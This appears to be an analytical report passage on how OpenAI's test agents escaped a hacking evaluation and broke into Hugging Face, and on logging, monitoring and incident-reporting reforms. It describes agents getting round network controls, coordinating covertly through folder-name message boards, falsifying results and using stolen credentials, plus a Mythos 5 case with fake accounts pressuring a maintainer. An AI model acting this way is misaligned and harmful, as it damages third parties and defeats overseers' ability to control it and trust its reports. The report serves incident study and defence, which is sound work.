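OpenAI reports no alert to its staff between the restart and 19 July, although the agents' largest attack took place in those twelve days. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent trying to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone looking into the blocked attempt, which in a hacking test may have seemed like a sign that the controls were working.

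The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had more reason than most customers to wonder whether its own agents were involved. It had been running a large hacking test that week, and on 26 May its agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that episode to the July attack, and whoever contacted Hugging Face may not have known about the May episode. If OpenAI had searched its own logs for unusual traffic to Hugging Face, it might have discovered its agents' connection to the July attack three days earlier. The search might also have returned a lot of ordinary traffic, since AI researchers use the site constantly.

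The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual requests from accounts connected with the software server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine underlying the server. At 17:34, an agent captured a flag by actually solving its task.

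OpenAI made the connection on 20 July through stolen credentials that both companies had found, nine days after agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. By OpenAI's account, agents had set off the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, and that attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without it, OpenAI might have had no alert to investigate, and the delay could easily have been longer.

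### Too much data, wrong expectations, poor escalation or haste

The volume of data explains some of the delay. Nobody was reading the transcripts in the first half of May or between 8 and 19 July, and there were too many for people to read them all. But volume doesn't explain the delay after staff noticed something. By 5 July they had one team's observation, two alerts and an outage to connect, which could all have been described on a single page.

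Wrong expectations explain more of what the responders missed. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team watches for outside intruders, while researchers are used to models that look for shortcuts. Agents that leave notes for one another to cheat fall somewhere between the two, so each group could reasonably have thought the other was responsible. The hacking test also offered an innocent explanation for suspicious activity in June and July, but not in May, when the agents were filling in spreadsheets and looking for protein data.

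The evidence for poor escalation is the most direct, because OpenAI admits it. The company said in its post of 26 August that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. It has since promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and who may stop a run, which suggests that both were unclear in July. Still, telling the leaders about the board might not have been enough. The responders on 27 June knew about it and advised against stopping the evaluation. If they had told the leaders about the board but added that it wasn't urgent, the leaders might well have agreed.

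The evidence that OpenAI acted in haste comes mostly from newspaper reports. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes similar complaints from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of the employees who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

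These reports are good evidence that people at OpenAI felt hurried and that executives had heard about the gap in monitoring. They are weaker evidence about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, because neither report links them to a deadline. Nearly all the relevant July agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so pausing their tests would not have directly delayed a product. But the hacking tests restarted about two days after OpenAI discovered that agents controlled one of its servers. That was enough time to repair the server but probably not to find out what the agents had been doing there, since the outside investigators later struggled with a single week of activity.

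Poor escalation and wrong expectations together seem to be the best explanation, since people rarely report something that doesn't seem strange to them. Haste may have made both worse by leaving less time to ask questions once the server was working again.

### OpenAI's admission and its critics

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post, published the same day, that they "should" have. It accepted only in the post that it ought to have responded earlier. OpenAI has not explained the difference, but it had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Axios also wrote that OpenAI had "missed and failed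 to act on" several warning signs.

The warnings also took a while to become public. In its first account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert two days earlier, but the post did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July or the team that had seen the board in May. The Black Hat talk on 5 August described the first message board and the outage, but Willison's timeline of the talk has no entry for the May sighting or the 27 June alert. Both are in the technical report that OpenAI published three weeks after the talk.

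Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. This is fair for the days of the attack, but on 27 June the monitoring did produce an alert, and people decided to let the run continue. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames greed and calls for the company's management to be replaced. OpenAI told The New York Times that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

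Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also count several missed chances, but they are more troubled that OpenAI chose its own investigators and decided what they could see. Their objection applies especially to these ten weeks. The outside investigators could check claims about the agents against about 1,300 transcripts, but nobody outside the company has published a comparable check of what its staff knew and decided. Emails, incident tickets and interviews with the on-call staff would be more useful for that than agent transcripts.

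### What more reading would have changed

Reading more of the agents' logs would have helped most during the period when nobody was checking them. OpenAI already had AI models monitoring the reasoning of agents in many of its main training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations behind the July incident. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That may somewhat overstate what monitoring would have achieved at the time, because OpenAI improved the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. But the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a monitor built without that knowledge would probably have flagged something. Monitoring in May might have caught the first notes before many other agents found them.

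An earlier alert would have helped only if someone was willing to act on it. Staff had already seen the message board in late May and on 27 June, so more transcripts would just have given them further examples. They needed to recognise that it was serious and to have a clear way to reach someone who could stop the runs.

The mistake of 5 July is harder to classify, because a little reading might have prevented it. OpenAI had kept the old server's storage, which should still have held the agents' messages. These messages were in ordinary text files, not the cramped folder names that later confused the outside investigators. Anyone who opened a few dozen of the files would probably have realised that agents were asking one another for help and sharing ways around their restrictions. This might have taken an hour, but the responders could get the server running again without doing it.

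## Making large deployments easier to audit

Before its agents start running, a company chooses what to log, which agents can reach one another, how many to run, and who may stop them. These choices determine much of what an auditor will have to work with. Some of the changes that would have helped in July have almost no drawbacks, but others would make the agents less useful or the tests less informative.

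### Better records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what investigators need to find the cause of an incident. An incident can come from the way developers built the system, the task and tools they gave it, or a mistake the agent made during the run. To tell these apart, investigators need logs from every component, including the filters and the software that passes text between the model and its tools. Each entry should include the time and identifiers for the session and the model. Investigators should also know the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

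Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed some of this earlier, including attaching an identifier to an agent's actions so that others can trace them to a particular agent and its user. They also foresaw that investigators might have to combine the logs of two agents if one continued the other's work, as happened with the two PHASEONE agents.

| Obstacle in July | Record that would reduce it | What an auditor would still have to find out |
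|---|---|---|
| Actions had no times | The time of every action | Whether an earlier action caused a later one |
| Many agents shared a login | A separate login and a permanent identifier for each agent | Which agents were working together |
| Messages had unknown readers | A list of the agents that retrieved each message | Whether a message changed what an agent did |
| Resets wiped parts of transcripts | A copy of each entry in separate storage | Whether the entry was true |
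| Agents falsified some results | A second record made outside the agent's computer | Why the agent did it |

Recording a time in each log entry is the easiest change. It adds about 20 characters per entry and would have prevented the errors of up to nine hours in the investigators' estimates.

Giving each agent its own login takes more administration, and it helps only if agents can't use each other's. In July, agents freely shared the logins they found. It would be safer for the network to attach an identifier to each agent's activity that the agent can't control. OpenAI had listed poor attribution of network activity among the risks its sandbox controls were meant to address, but many of its agents still used the same login.

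A list of which agents retrieved each message would be much more useful on a channel that delivered messages one at a time than it would have been on July's message board, where an agent could fetch thousands of entries at once and ignore nearly all of them.

Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, argues that agents' records should be kept in storage that the agents cannot change and that accepts additions but no edits. This would protect entries from resets and later tampering, but it would also preserve any entry that was false when written. Haldar therefore also wants something other than the agent's own computer to record what the agent does.

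OpenAI may already have had such a record. The company reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Yet the outside investigators found falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts they received. If both statements are true, they probably refer to different logs, and an auditor should ask for both sets.

### What fuller records cost

Storing agent logs is cheap, although Srikumar and Nguyen warn that a bank that logged every step of every agent would find the cost of keeping and processing the logs impractical. At about four characters per token, 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each take up roughly 5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. If a bank ran 10,000 agents that each added a million tokens a day, it would collect about 15 terabytes a year. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, storing a year's logs would cost under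 $400 a month.

Analysing the logs costs far more than storing them (roughly $300 per transcript in July), so it makes sense to store everything and analyse only part of it. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network engineers coped with volume by recording, for example, one packet in 1,000. This works well for measuring traffic, but a company that kept a random one in 1,000 of its agents' messages would have both a message and its reply for only one in a million such pairs.

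Privacy is a harder problem, because the logs of an agent that reads someone's email contain that email. Chan and colleagues suggest giving most people only summary statistics, and requiring anyone who wants records that identify a user to show a compelling need. Companies also limit how long they keep data. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to delete customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days, or after up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules.

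Keeping logs for thirty days would have been too short for several recent incidents. OpenAI has traced the first file an agent wrote to its shared server to 20 April, three months before the company connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic found one of these cases in August, seven months after it happened. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where an incident would be more likely or more serious, even if nobody has reported one.

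### Fewer connections between agents

The number of possible pairs falls quickly when agents work in small, separate groups. For example, 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs in a single group, but only 5,400 when split into 120 groups of ten. Auditors could also sample whole groups, which would keep most exchanges intact.

OpenAI intended complete isolation in July, but its software server did not keep its users' activity apart. Under its new plan, high-risk agents run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services they share, so it will have to run and maintain more separate systems. The plan assumes that agents may get through any single layer, which is sensible because the agents found several flaws that nobody knew about.

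A company can give agents that need to cooperate one official channel and log everything on it. OpenAI already has a collaboration tool for this purpose and trains its models to use it. But it found that agents in training had occasionally improvised other channels when the tool was switched off. It believes that training with the tool had taught them that collaborating is useful. A company with an official channel would still have to look for unofficial ones, and training agents to use the official channel may even make unofficial ones more likely.

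### Fewer reasons to cheat

Since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, removing those tasks would probably have prevented much of the trouble. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra argued for removing training tasks that reward cheating rather than penalising the cheating that developers catch, because penalties leave agents with a strong drive to cheat and a reason to hide it.

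But a test of dangerous abilities needs hard tasks. A better model may be able to solve some of the 198 unsolved tasks, and those are the ones that would reveal a new ability. As a compromise, experts could check the unsolved tasks, and agents could get credit for arguing well that a task is impossible. Some broken tasks would still get through. The spreadsheet task that led an agent to probe the server in May was impossible by accident, and OpenAI says the scale of its training makes such accidents hard to avoid.

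Limiting how long agents can work would also help. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when it allowed them more reasoning, and it had allowed some of them far more than its products do. But the test was meant to measure what the model can do with enough time, and a lower limit would hide some of that.

### A budget for human review

A company can also limit the number of agents to what its staff can review. Suppose that software flags some transcripts and people read each flagged one in full:

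*agents per week = review hours per week ÷ (share of transcripts flagged × hours to read one transcript)*

Ten reviewers working 40 hours each have 400 hours. If each agent produces one transcript, they can support the following numbers of agents.

| Share flagged | Transcripts of 1 million tokens | Transcripts of 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 152 | 30 |
| 1% | 762 | 152 |
| 0.1% | 7,619 | 1,524 |

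If reviewers also have to read four other agents' transcripts to understand each flagged one, all these numbers are divided by five. A company running 20,000 agents a week, with 1% of transcripts flagged and a million tokens in each transcript, would need about 260 reviewers even if the agents never interacted.

The formula also assumes that flags arrive at a steady rate, but interacting agents tend to misbehave together. If software had correctly flagged all 1,200 agents on the July board, ten reviewers would have needed three years to read their transcripts. A company therefore needs spare reviewers, or a rule against starting new runs until the backlog is cleared. Keeping agents in small groups would also limit how many flags one bad idea could cause.

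Large AI companies are unlikely to accept limits this low, and Anthropic's search for further break-ins illustrates their scale. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed more than 750 years to review them. Ten people could have finished in a week only if Claude had first cleared all but about one in 3,800.

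The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January break-in because it left out a set of transcripts from agents with internet access. A review budget has the same weakness because it covers only the agents the company knows to review.

Reviewers should also spend some time on unflagged transcripts. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent that had to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, its answer was close enough to pass, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they read how the agent had reached it.

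Passi and Singh also mention five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read, so ten reviewers could check nearly 800 such logs in a week. Reading everything is therefore sometimes feasible for small tasks, though checking this answer on a map would be much quicker.

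### OpenAI's plan for live monitoring

OpenAI's plan combines more secure research systems, live monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, training that discourages misbehaviour, and a clearer response to incidents. OpenAI has extended the monitoring to training and testing, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers, and on tools to stop every run of a given test or type of agent.

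A person can read about 1% of a million-token transcript in 30 minutes. Because the rule makes a pause the default, responders can stop an incident before they understand it. The rule might have changed the outcome on 27 June. The alert that day was not false, so under the new rule the on-call staff should have paused the test, provided that the rule also covers alerts from ordinary security tools.

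Pausing by default makes false alarms more disruptive. With 20,000 runs a week and serious false alarms in 1% of them, staff would face more than one unnecessary pause an hour. They would probably start looking for reasons to dismiss the alerts.

### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says safeguards it uses in its products would have identified the July activity as unsafe. This claim covers several safeguards, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

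- **Screening for dangerous hacking.** This would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. But the test consists of hacking, so the screening would presumably also have flagged agents that attacked only their assigned targets. It would have been little help in finding the ones that had left the test.
- **Codex's instructions and surrounding software.** In preliminary experiments, these reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its previous level. If that held in July, about seven agents might have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. So few agents might never have organised themselves, although it took only one to find the working credentials.
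- **The Codex reviewer.** This is the most relevant safeguard, because it judges each risky action before it happens, and it did well in OpenAI's trial on runs from the incident.

OpenAI had switched these safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Turning them all back on would defeat that purpose, but using a reviewer that blocked only actions outside the test might not.

### Why one early act is easier to catch

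A monitor only has to decide whether an action is allowed. It doesn't need to know who PHASEONE is or what an agent plans to do with the result. It also gets many chances. More than 50 agents joined the July board within a few hours of the first message. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of noticing each one, its chance of noticing at least one would have been

*1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%*

A larger number of steps helps a monitor, which succeeds if it catches any one of them, but makes events harder to explain afterwards, because an auditor has to trace every step. An auditor who can trace each step with 93% reliability has less than an even chance of tracing a chain of ten.

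The 99.5% figure holds only if the monitor's misses are unrelated, which is an optimistic assumption when the agents are copies of one model. If the monitor doesn't recognise one agent's note as a message, it may overlook the other 49 for the same reason.

A monitor that judges one action at a time can also miss harm that comes from several actions that are each acceptable. Chan and colleagues suggest combining information from many agents and flagging their joint activity when it passes a threshold. In July, simply counting the agents that wrote to a server meant for downloads might have been enough. A count like that would not have saved the customer records in the database example, where four agents each took one ordinary step.

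Monitoring could also become less reliable as companies act on it. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models punished for reasoning about cheating learned to hide it. Cotra therefore wants developers to keep the monitors that alert staff separate from the methods that reward models in training. She accepts that some pressure to hide problems would remain, because a company that withdraws a model after reading its reasoning may replace it with one that hides the problem better.

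### The case for ordinary engineering

Haldar regards the July incident as more a systems problem than a failure to give the models the right goals. The agents could falsify their own records, the set-up was deliberately permissive, and basic monitoring of traffic in and out of the sandboxes could have raised the alarm. Haldar thinks any experienced operations engineer should have demanded such monitoring.

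The agents shared a login and a server, and most of OpenAI's new security measures are standard practice. If the agents had been better separated, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened the way it did.

But OpenAI had some of the monitoring that Haldar calls for, and that monitoring produced the alert of 27 June. More alerts like it would have gone to the same people. Srikumar and Nguyen, discussing a similar argument, add that restrictions work only against failures that somebody has predicted. Few people had predicted that agents would use folder names on a software server as a message board.

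### Replaying an incident

Investigators can sometimes learn why an agent did something by rerunning the situation with one thing changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in its own testing in July 2026, separate from OpenAI's incident.

AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

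In August, AISI could not say to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, because its analysis so far had produced mixed results. Reading more of the logs might not have settled this, since an agent can write, as an excuse, that its victim is imaginary.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore built simulated copies of the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They compared the model's actions with its answers to direct questions about the situation. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not make attacks less frequent, according to AISI. So a mistaken belief that its targets were simulated can't fully explain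 the attacks.

Replay results are also ambiguous, because the targets really are simulated. A model that suspects this is right, even if its reasons are bad. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to tell whether they had improved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it thinks the situation is simulated.

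Replays also take many runs. Nine cases in 43 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%. Researchers would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that cut the rate from 20% to 10%. A computer can complete and check those 400 runs far faster than a person can read 400 transcripts, provided software can recognise an attack when it happens.

For OpenAI's incident, researchers could take the moment when an agent discovered the board, run it 200 times, and change the messages on the board. For example, they could remove the messages that assigned work to see whether agents joined the attack anyway. They could also tell agents that the scorer would not check their transcripts. Nobody could replay the whole week this way, because it involved too many agents and too much depended on chance, such as one agent coming across working credentials.

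This requires the same version of the model and the same settings, as Ezell and colleagues point out. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, four days before the outside investigators arrived. Its caution is understandable, because agents running on the model had just broken into another company. Cotra considers the model extremely valuable for research and wants OpenAI's staff, and ideally outsiders, to be able to test it under much tighter security. Researchers could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and remained available, though it might not behave like the research model.

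### Reporting an incident and explaining it

Laws that set deadlines for AI companies mostly concern reporting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) states that, starting in January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that California's SB 53 already requires reports within 15 days. The table shows when these deadlines would have fallen if both laws had applied and the reporting periods had started when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

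| Days after 20 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement |
| 3 | New York's deadline |
| 12 | The outside investigators submit a draft without confident conclusions |
| 15 | California's deadline |
| 27 | The investigators' third and last visit ends |
| 37 | OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI could have reported by either deadline that the attack had happened, but nobody could have explained it by then. The investigators needed four weeks from their first visit to publication. AISI took longer with its case, publishing its first report on 4 August and its study of the model's behaviour more than eleven weeks later, on 23 October.

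It seems better to require two documents than to extend the deadline, which would give investigators more time but delay the warning to victims. The first document could state which systems and models were involved, who may be affected, whether the activity has stopped, and which records the company has preserved. The second, explaining the incident, could follow in stages. Ezell and colleagues make a related distinction between what a company should report and the fuller, more sensitive records it should keep for investigators who ask.

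Deadlines also depend on someone recognising an incident. If a deadline applies only once a company decides that something serious has happened, the alerts of 27 June and 5 July might never have triggered one. Cotra said on the podcast that there is no mandatory or industry-standard process for tracking incidents like these. California's law was already in force, so she may have meant incidents that stay inside a company or fall outside the law's definition.

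The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or lending. These systems must record events automatically, companies must keep the logs for at least six months, and people must be able to oversee the systems effectively. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, which probably wouldn't apply to an internal hacking test anyway.

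The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues quote, developers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyze the root cause. The qualification is reasonable, since developers can't report what their records don't contain, but a company with poor records would have to explain less unless regulators also enforced the logging duties.

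### Giving reviewers time and authority

Passi and Singh criticise oversight that people can't exercise in practice, such as a pause button for someone who can't tell when to press it. They argue that people overseeing an agent need to know what it can do and how it fails, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in in time. OpenAI's responders on 27 June seem mainly to have lacked knowledge of what a message board could lead to.

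More reliable agents can make auditing harder, because people become complacent when they rarely see a failure. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide beforehand what counts as an incident, who can halt an agent or demand its logs, and who can order an independent review. Organisations should also make access to those logs a condition of buying an agent, so that they don't depend on the seller's goodwill after something goes wrong.

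Reviewers also need training, expert knowledge of the agents' work, and paid time to review. The ten reviewers in the budget would cost about $2 million a year at $100 an hour. Naming one existing employee as responsible is much cheaper, but Passi and Singh warn that this person may take the blame for failures they had no way to prevent.
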